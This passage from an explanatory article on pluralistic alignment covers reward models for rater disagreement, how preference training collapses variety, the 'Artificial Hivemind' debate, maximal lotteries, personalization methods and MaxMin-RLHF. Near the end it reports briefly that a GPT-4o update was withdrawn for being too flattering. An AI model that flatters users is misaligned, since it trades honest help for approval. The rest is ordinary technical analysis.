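| Revised mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicts correctly, so disagreement among raters keeps it well below 100%. The revised model is as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model and detects disputes better than chance. The classifier detects them best on HelpSteer2, but its accuracy is 2.4 points lower.

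These gains are modest. A detection score of 0.615 means that, given one disputed and one agreed pair, the model picks out the disputed one 62% of the time. If a developer flagged the tenth of MultiPref pairs that the model scored as most disputed, about 20% of the flagged pairs would be sharp disputes, compared with 11% overall, and more than four-fifths of the sharp disputes would go unflagged. These estimates assume that the model's scores for disputed and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and that all other pairs behave like agreed ones. Flagging could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more raters, but it can't replace the raters.

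### Measuring the spread, and penalizing it

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the predicted distributions to estimate how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset:

r² = variance of the mean rewards / (variance of the mean rewards + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 would mean that the responses account for all the variation in reward, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden context. On Anthropic's data, the mean-and-variance model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and only 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. The lower values for the combined data show that both models detected the mix of two different questions without labels for which question each comparison answered.

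The two versions differ so much on the same data that a single r² means little. The value also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose three notes have mean rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 1 among raters. Then r² is 0.40. Adding a nonsensical fourth note with a mean of −5 and the same variance raises it to 0.88, although raters disagree about the first three exactly as before. Like a count of votes, r² can't separate lasting differences of taste from guesswork.

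Developers can also penalize responses whose predicted scores are widely spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution instead of the mean. For the mean-and-variance model, this is μ − 2.33σ. They tested this method on jailbreak prompts, where the standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases.

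| Model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the bottom 1% point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both models that predicted a distribution did worse than the standard model when they scored answers by the mean, so predicting a distribution was not protection by itself. Penalizing a wide spread helped because harmful answers to these prompts are good by one criterion and bad by the other, which gives their scores a wide spread.

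On questions of taste, the same penalty favors responses that nobody strongly dislikes. One MultiPref user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky," Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Suppose a reply full of invented words has a mean reward of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, because some people love it and others find it tiresome. A tamer reply has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalized scores are about −3.3 and 3.8, so the tamer reply wins, although people like it less on average. A low score for a jailbreak can mean serious harm, while a low score for the recipe means that someone was mildly annoyed. A developer who penalizes both equally will train the model out of styles that some users would have chosen.

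### Differences in the strength of preference

Raters may also agree on which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, built this into direct preference optimization (DPO). In ordinary DPO, the β in the implied scores is a fixed number, often 0.1. MixDPO treats β as varying from one judgment to the next:

loss = −log(average over β of σ(β × difference))

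Here σ is again the logistic function, and the difference is the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected responses, leaving out β. Training fits the distribution of β along with the policy. The researchers tried log-normal and gamma distributions, both of which allow only positive values.

The change matters most for votes that go strongly against what the policy has learned. If the difference is −60 and β is fixed at 0.1, the loss is about 6. If β is instead equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its average is the same, but the loss is only about 2.2 and the vote influences the policy roughly a sixth as much. That is useful if the vote was a slip, but if it came from a rater with a settled minority taste, training now gives that rater's preference less weight.

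MixDPO also can't represent opposite tastes. Because β is always positive, every value in the distribution implies a preference for the same response, whether strong or weak. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. Their method would still rank one of the three notes first.

Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, were trained on three datasets. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's responses with its responses before preference training.

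| Dataset and model | Wins with DPO | Wins with MixDPO, log-normal | Wins with MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Imai and colleagues emphasize the gain of 11.2 points on PRISM, which they chose for its variety of values, but only five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia, and two are large losses by the gamma version on Anthropic's data. The log-normal version looks safer, since it never did worse than DPO here.

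The variance of the learned distributions of β is also a rough measure of variety. It fell quickly on Anthropic's data and stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment, which draw on more diverse raters and prompts. Imai and colleagues interpret this as greater variation in the strength of preferences. However, when raters have opposite tastes, their votes nearly cancel, and a model that allows only one direction of preference can fit them only as weak preferences. The variance may therefore partly reflect disagreements that the method leaves out.

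On PRISM, MixDPO with Pythia also widened the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses across groups defined by age, gender and education. This measure comes directly from human choices, but the gap can also widen because a policy has become more extreme on pairs it already ranked correctly. The win rates depend instead on verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo, and PRISM deliberately includes controversial prompts. If GPT-4 Turbo picks a winner in disputed pairs as often as the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested, some of the extra wins may reflect its preferences more than those of the people who disagreed.

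## Training toward one winner, and training that keeps several answers

Users see only what the trained policy writes, and training can turn a tiny gap between two reward model scores into a large difference in how often the policy writes each response. For the three notes, the fitted scores are 0.134 for the warm note B, 0.067 for the brief note A and −0.202 for the formal note C. The gap between B and A corresponds to a predicted 51.7% chance that a rater prefers B to A, which is nearly even.

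### How small gaps grow

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average score after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The solution has a simple form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take from Rafailov and colleagues:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this formula. The first term does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the formula exactly.

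For any two responses, Z(x) cancels out:

new odds = starting odds × exp(score gap / β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(score gap) is the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Dividing the gap by β raises those odds to the power 1/β, which is the 20th power if β is 0.05. The table is for a starting policy that writes the three notes equally often.

| β | A (brief) | B (warm) | C (formal) |
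|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 79% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost never |

With β at 0.05, the formal note appears about once in a thousand responses, although 25 of the 100 raters like it best. Training also magnifies mistakes in the scores. Although 65 raters prefer A to B, the fitted scores put B slightly ahead because of the cycle, and the policy writes B almost four times as often as A.

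Developers usually stop training before the policy reaches this optimum, so a real policy may keep more variety than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early helps somewhat, but point out that training still moves the policy toward the same optimum.

### Collapse inherited from the starting policy

The starting policy, the other factor in the formula, can also make training lose an answer that many people like, even when β isn't small. Xiao and colleagues show this by setting β to 1, the value at which the scores alone would reproduce the raters' predicted odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response 1 to response 2, but the starting policy writes response 2 ninety-nine times as often as response 1. After training, response 1 makes up only 2.3% of the two. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards some people's preferences,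 "preference collapse". They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the starting policy doesn't remove the bias.

To check how common such lopsided odds are, they had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, write two responses to each prompt. The starting policy usually gave one of the two nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

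However, this measurement compares two exact texts, which probably overstates the problem for anyone who cares about kinds of answers. A 27-word formal note can be worded in far more ways than an 11-word brief one, so a policy that writes both kinds equally often will still give any particular formal note a much smaller probability.

### Raters who favor familiar text

The starting policy's tendencies can also affect the scores through the raters' preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favor familiar text, in line with findings from cognitive psychology. They call this "typicality bias" and consider it a central cause of mode collapse, the tendency of trained models to give a narrow range of responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that raters tend to choose the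 response that a base model (one trained only to continue text) gives a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. More data won't remove this bias, because a reward model that fits the raters perfectly also learns to favor familiar text.

Even a slight bias could matter. Suppose two responses are equally good, the starting policy writes the more familiar one 80% of the time, and a preference for familiarity leads 51.7% of raters to choose it. With β at 0.05, the trained policy writes it 94% of the time.

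It is less clear whether this preference for familiar wording is a bias. Equally correct responses needn't be equally good, and familiar wording is often easier to read. A rater who prefers a plain sentence to a strained one for that reason isn't making a mistake. The case for correcting the preference is stronger when the user asks for a poem or a metaphor and wants to be surprised.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

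If raters everywhere tend to prefer familiar responses, models from different companies might end up giving the same answers. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human votes per item, also had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, then compared responses by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

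Jiang and colleagues found that language models often give similar responses to the same prompt, a pattern they call the "Artificial Hivemind." The average similarity of one model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight models on average, and two models from the Qwen family once wrote the same motto word for word. When the models wrote metaphors about time, the responses fell into two visible groups, one about a river and one about a weaver.

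Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because any two responses to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, they looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label each text.

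| Pairs of responses | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labeled by a model) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustered) | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. But same-prompt pairs score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which allows a rough estimate of repetition. Even if every pair with a shared idea scored above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of same-prompt pairs would have to share an idea for 61% of them to score that high. The estimate is rough because the figures come from partly different sets of models and prompts.

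People might repeat each other just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much human answers to these prompts vary, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Their reanalysis of the time metaphors corrects the original description but doesn't make the models look more inventive. In 2,150 responses from the original study, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 new responses from a more recent set of 15 models, 80.5% used the river. Much of the remaining variety came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a favorable example for the original claim.

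The figure of eight models is hard to interpret because no one knows what number to expect from 25 independent writers. The 50 most similar responses would all come from one model if each model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable, so eight is closer to distinct styles.

The two teams also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that responses remained similar under min-p, a rule for sampling words that is meant to add variety. As Schaeffer and colleagues quote them, they concluded that solutions "are needed at the model training level." Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling rule reveals little about other methods, especially since an earlier reanalysis found no evidence that min-p adds variety. Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious. It calls training one crucial component among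 several and describes the unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five rewordings of the prompt, chosen in advance. One asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five usually made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could label. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of responses that the model could not label roughly doubled. The researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

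Both teams' data support the claim that models repeat themselves and each other a good deal by default, and that changing the prompt reduces some measures of that repetition. The data don't show that models are less varied than people, or that preference training causes the repetition. Kirk and colleagues provide better evidence on the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues cite them as finding less varied outputs after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

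### Matching the split among raters

One remedy is to train the policy to write each response about as often as the scores suggest that people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues take the starting policy out of the objective and reward randomness instead:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

The average of −log π is the policy's Shannon entropy, so training balances high scores against variety. The best policy makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r). For the three notes, this gives the first row of the table above (A 35%, B 38%, C 27%), regardless of the starting policy.

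On real text, this method at first produced nonsense. Almost every possible string of words is meaningless, and the reward model probably didn't score those strings low enough to make up for their number. Perplexity reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore rewarded randomness only among responses that were reasonably probable under the starting policy, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. The remaining mismatch between the policy's odds and the reward model's, measured by KL divergence, was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 after standard training. For OPT-1.3B, it was 0.68, compared with 1.16.

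These figures measure agreement with a reward model, not with people, so for the three notes, a policy that matches the reward model copies its mistake about A and B. Near-copies are a problem here too. If the policy can write the warm note in two almost identical versions with the same score, the share of warm notes rises from 38% to 55%.

Matching is also a bad idea when one side is wrong. If 90% of raters prefer a response with the correct dose of a drug to one with a wrong dose, a policy that matches that split gives the wrong dose 10% of the time. Even when the disagreement is only about taste, matching suits fewer users. If 70% of users want a brief note and 30% want a warm one, always writing the brief note suits 70% of them, while writing each note in proportion to its support suits 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

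Several sets of scores together can reproduce the raters' cycle, which no single set can do. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small collection of reward functions that together match the observed votes. Three functions, one for each order of the notes, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, would reproduce every majority exactly. A policy that drew one function at random using those weights, then wrote the note it scored highest, would send A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%.

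### Lotteries over responses

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model at all. Developers train a network to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

In practice, the policy trains against earlier versions of itself. If a prompt has a fixed list of responses and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that no single response or other mixture of responses beats it in more than half of comparisons on average.

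The lottery for the three notes depends only on the majority margins. A beats B by 30 points (65 to 35), B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. When three responses form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery is A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Against an opponent that always sends B, for example, it gains 30 points 50% of the time and loses 50 points 30% of the time, for an average of zero (0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0). B, the warm note, appears least often even though more raters accept it than either of the others.

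The next table compares the lottery with other policies. The last column gives the highest rate at which any of the three groups of raters receives its last choice.

| Policy | Rater gets first choice | Rater gets an accepted note | Worst-placed group gets its last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Always B | 35% | 75% | 100% |
| Standard training, β = 0.05 | 36% | 73% | 79% |
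| Matching the fitted scores | 34% | 67% | 38% |
| Maximal lottery | 34.5% | 65.5% | 50% |
| Equal chances | 33% | 67% | 33% |

In both of the first two columns, the lottery does worse than always sending B. No other lottery could beat the best single note in either column, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Randomizing therefore preserves variety but doesn't serve the average person better.

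The maximal lottery does spread the disappointment. If the assistant always sends B, the same 25 raters get their last choice every time, while under the lottery no group gets its last choice more than half the time. A developer who cares mainly about spreading disappointment would do even better by giving each note an equal chance.

The table also leaves out any benefit people get from variety itself, which a count of satisfied users can't measure. If every student in a class of thirty asks for a metaphor about time, each may be happy with the river, but the teacher reads the same metaphor thirty times. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

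Another argument for the maximal lottery is its worst-case performance. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for a setting where η measures how decisive raters are. For large η, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times the lottery's, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller ratio. The table is consistent with this result, because a method with the best guarantee over all possible populations can still do worse than a simpler rule for these 100 raters.

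A more serious limitation is that the lottery often doesn't randomize. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, it mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by majority. If the assistant could send only A or B, the lottery would always choose A, and the 35 raters who prefer B would never get it. The result would be the same if only 51 raters preferred A. For the five raters who want answers of different lengths, it would always choose 150 words. Nash learning keeps several answers when majorities form a cycle, which doesn't necessarily protect a minority. In practice, developers also penalize distance from the starting policy, which may preserve some of its variety.

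Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well. Adding a second copy of the warm note would leave the total share of warm notes at 20%. But Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can change the lottery, however small the difference.

### Rewarding variety among good answers

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several methods that train for variety directly. One of them, DivPO, changes how training examples are selected in order to keep responses that are high-quality but rare. Suppose a model writes ten good notes, of which seven are warm, two are brief and one is formal. Ordinary selection would keep the note with the highest score, probably a warm one. A filter that favors rare responses would first discard any note that isn't good enough and then keep the formal one. If formal notes became common as a result, they would lose this advantage.

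The survey also covers work by Chung and colleagues, who give unusual responses more weight in the training objective. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains on a range of valid outputs to control variation in style.

The quality check matters most, since a reward for being different would otherwise favor nonsense. An acceptable set works better for this check than a ranking because it separates good responses from bad ones without ordering the good ones. Rewarding difference still leaves the average user less satisfied, however. Only 60 of the 100 raters accept the formal note, so a method that sends it more often because it is rare will please fewer people than one that always sends the warm note.

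Developers also need to measure how much responses differ, but the available measures are doubtful. An embedding may overlook differences in tone. It may also overstate differences, as in the rewording experiment, where the embeddings became much more varied while the number of ideas hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no measure has yet passed a test against human judgments at the scale at which researchers now use it. The best alternative they mention is a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on human-written responses for *NoveltyBench*. Given one pair of responses that people consider equivalent and one that they don't, it ranks the two pairs correctly 81% of the time.

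A model's answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse by comparison with a target, such as a set of human answers, and finds that some models are more varied than the target. Supervised fine-tuning brought variety closer to the target whether a model started with too little or too much. Setting a target is more sensible than rewarding variety without limit, but someone still has to choose whose answers to use. If the target came from the same narrow group as the raters, the model would learn only that group's range of answers.

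### Offering several versions, or asking

An assistant can also show the user more than one version and let the user choose, instead of leaving the choice to chance. All three notes total only 59 words. Some current models already offer several versions unprompted. Of the 750 new metaphor responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 offered several options, and most of those came from five of the 15 models.

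Developers can encourage such lists without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several responses and a probability for each. The probabilities may not add much, though. On simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared that method's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request reached 92.4% coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8% with GPT-4o, while the original prompt reached 89.3% and 77.6%.

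Reading several versions of a long report would be tiresome, so the assistant could first ask a question such as "Is this for a friend or a client?" The user can answer in a second, and the answer may settle the tone. For a two-line note, most people would probably rather get a draft and edit it themselves.

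## Fitting answers to groups and individuals

An assistant that asks about tone before every note soon becomes a nuisance, so it helps if the assistant can learn what each user likes. No single note is the first choice of more than 40 of the 100 raters, but a system that knew each person's ranking could give all 100 their favorite. Two questions would be enough to identify a person's ranking. Anyone who prefers the brief note A to the formal note C must rank the notes A, B, C, and a choice between B and C separates the other two groups.

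Real users are harder to sort. Their tastes don't fall into three types, some of their answers are guesses, and the assistant has to predict what they will like on prompts they haven't sent yet. A separate reward model for each person would typically need thousands of that person's judgments, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Pooling everyone's judgments avoids the need for so many from each person, but opposite tastes, such as preferences for formal and casual answers, then cancel out, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

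### Shared components and personal weights

Several methods take a middle course by assuming that people differ along a few shared dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose a similar one. In both, a network gives each response several component scores instead of one, and each user has a short list of weights:

score for a user = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

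Suppose the two components are shortness and warmth. The table gives invented component scores for the three notes and the resulting scores for three users who weight the components differently.

| Note | Shortness | Warmth | User 1 (weights 0.75, 0.25) | User 2 (weights 0.2, 0.8) | User 3 (weights −0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 2 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| B (warm) | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.80 | −1.50 |
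| C (formal) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

The last three columns reproduce the three rankings. User 3 dislikes both shortness and warmth, which requires negative weights. PReF allows these, but LoRe's weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. With these two components, LoRe could never rank C above B, because B is shorter and warmer. It would need a third component, such as formality, to rank C first for the 25 raters who like it best.

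The developer first collects comparisons labeled by rater, then uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit the components and every rater's weights together. For a new user, the components stay fixed and only the user's weights need to be learned. A beats B by one point on shortness and loses by two on warmth, so a user who prefers A probably puts more than twice as much weight on shortness as on warmth. PReF chooses each question by finding the pair on which its prediction for this user is least certain. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

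*PAL* (2024) instead describes each user by an ideal point and scores a response by how close it comes to that point. An ideal point can represent a user who wants an answer of 150 words, whereas a fixed weight on word count can only favor the longest answer or the shortest. LoRe could learn a component that measures closeness to 150 words, but users with other ideal lengths would need more components. In PAL, each ideal point is a weighted mix of a few prototypes that all users share. A second version lets the prototypes depend on the prompt, so it can represent someone who wants a formal note for a client and a brief one for a friend.

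Once it has personal scores, the assistant can write several candidate responses and send the one that scores highest for this user, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate language model for each person.

### Results with real raters and with simulated ones

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used judgments from 20 of the workers to learn the components. They then learned weights for each of the other 20 from 50 of that worker's judgments, and predicted the worker's choices on new pairs. The first two rows below differ only in how many judgments each of the first 20 workers contributed.

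| Test | New users | Judgments per new user | Single reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 100 judgments per training worker | 20 real workers | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 judgments per training worker | 20 real workers | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM conversations | 643 real participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

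The gain on Reddit summaries was 6.2 percentage points with the smaller training set but 2.4 with the larger one, because the single reward model improved much more from the extra data. Workers had labeled about 4,000 pairs on average, so a developer could have trained the single model on far more data, and the gap might have narrowed further. Neither model predicted the workers' choices especially well. Raters in the original project agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, so another worker's vote would probably have been a better predictor.

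The ten-point gain on PRISM is larger, which is surprising because four judgments reveal little about anyone's weights. Some of the gain may come from LoRe's shared components fitting the data better than a single score does, rather than from personalization. Giving each user someone else's weights would test this. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the personal weights would account for little of the gain.

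Bose and colleagues built each simulated user as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The 93.3% shows that LoRe can find such weights when they exist, but it doesn't show that people's tastes have this form. The same caution applies to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which reports that 30 ranked examples are enough to adapt a reward model to one user. Its users were also simulated, with preferences built from 13 measurable features such as length and the number of adverbs.

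Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using components learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 pairs each compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). With simulated users and a language model as judge, PReF had won 83% of comparisons after ten choices. The volunteers compared the adapted answers only with GPT-4o's default, not with answers chosen by a single reward model. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, shortening every answer would also have beaten the default, without any personalization.

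Automatic judges are a weak substitute for the user in tests of personalized answers. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), researchers trained several reward models to predict human ratings of such answers, but the correlation with the ratings reached only about 0.3. Strong language models used as judges, such as GPT-5.4, did about as well. This is partly because the human raters agreed with each other only moderately. The paper recommends that, ideally, the intended user should judge the answer.

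### Pairs that can reveal a taste

A comparison gives information only about the qualities in which the two responses differ. If two notes are equally warm, warmth cancels out of the difference between their scores, whatever weight the user puts on it. Someone could judge a hundred such pairs without revealing whether they like warmth. Adding raters wouldn't help, because the two notes in each pair would still be equally warm.

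In practice, a model that writes several responses to the same prompt often repeats itself. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, shows that existing ways of collecting comparisons cannot teach a model certain preferences. The dataset therefore uses sets of responses prompted to differ from each other, instead of responses sampled independently. Some pairs should also differ in only one quality, because if two notes differ in both length and warmth, a vote between them doesn't show which one decided it.

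PReF also requires several people to judge the same pairs of responses. PRISM's participants each judged responses from their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gaps with judgments from language models. They say so many of their experiments are synthetic because overlapping human judgments are scarce.

### Settings for tone and style

Users of commercial assistants can also state their preferences directly. In November 2024, Anthropic announced preset styles for Claude (formal, concise and explanatory) and let users create their own from writing samples. OpenAI has offered custom instructions, a text box for standing requests, since 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's presets included Professional, Friendly, Candid and Efficient.

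OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for being too flattering and discussed it in an April 2025 post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, it wrote, "a single default can't capture every preference." It promised to let users choose from several default personalities and said it was looking for ways to include broader public feedback in the defaults.

A written setting is easier to inspect and change than a list of learned weights, but people may find it hard to describe what they like. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM's participants had written for their ideal assistant. Answers that followed the instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7% of the time after five judgments. However, a language model played the participants, so the test doesn't show that the participants themselves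 would have preferred PReF's answers.

### Choosing a default for unknown users

New users and people who never look at the settings still get the default. The developer has to choose it by some rule, and different reasonable rules lead to different defaults. Suppose we know how much each group of raters benefits from each note, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | A (brief) | B (warm) | C (formal) |
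|---|---|---|---|
| 40 raters (A, B, C) | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 35 raters (B, C, A) | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| 25 raters (C, A, B) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Average over all 100 | 7.3 | 6.15 | 6.9 |
| Worst-off group | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Majority voting gives no answer, because each note wins one comparison and loses one. B has the highest Borda score, and a fitted reward model would rank the notes in the same order as their Borda scores. A has the highest average utility, and the rule of doing the best for the worst-off group selects C.

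The last two rules need more information than rankings provide. Each note is some group's last choice, so the worst-off rule depends on how bad each last choice is. If the 40 raters got 2 from the formal note instead of 4, every ranking would stay the same, but the worst-off rule would choose A.

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes making the choice of rule explicit. The system learns personal reward models for a number of people, using components and weights like LoRe's, and treats these models as a jury. For each prompt, the language model writes several candidates, the reward models rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices. For the notes, it removes C, whose 25 supporters then move to A, and A beats B 65 to 35. Instant runoff also avoids a known weakness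 of the Borda count, which is that near-copies of a candidate can change the outcome.

Freedman demonstrated the system with simulated jurors meant to reflect the moral outlooks of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The choice of voting rule and jurors could change the result considerably. The design lets outsiders inspect both choices and lets a developer replace the rule without retraining anything, but its jurors are models of people. If they predict real votes no better than LoRe did, the system may count votes that the people they represent wouldn't have cast.

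### Protecting the worst-off group

An early proposal for the worst-off rule came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first proved what they call an impossibility result about training on a single reward. For each group of raters, they define the alignment gap as the loss from using the pooled policy instead of the policy that would be best for that group. They show that

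gap for a group ≥ k × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε is a measure of how far its preferences stand apart from those of other groups, and k depends on the model and the training settings. A small group with unusual preferences therefore has the largest guaranteed loss.

The name "impossibility" slightly overstates the theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues. When groups want different things, no single policy can be best for every group, including the one Chakraborty and colleagues recommend. The theorem supports personalization at least as well as it supports any particular default.

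The method has two steps. The first sorts raters into groups without using demographic labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. The second step trains one policy. In each round, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and adjusts the policy to raise that score.

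With the invented benefits above, this procedure would choose a policy that mixes the notes instead of always sending C. Sending A, B and C about 36%, 31% and 32% of the time gives every group an average benefit of 6.8, while always sending C guarantees 4.

All the experiments used simulated groups. In one, GPT-4 played raters with two opposite sets of preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equally large, but only 42% when the first group was ten times as large. Its accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

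Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on three such pairs of groups, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the starting model.

| Second group in | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the single reward model trained on ten-to-one data. But the raters used to find the groups were evenly divided, so the single model trained on equal groups is the fairer comparison. Over that model, the gains were 8, 2 and 3 points, and with only 50 test prompts the smaller ones could easily be due to chance. Much of the harm to the minority came from the imbalance in the data, which a developer who knew the groups could correct by weighting.

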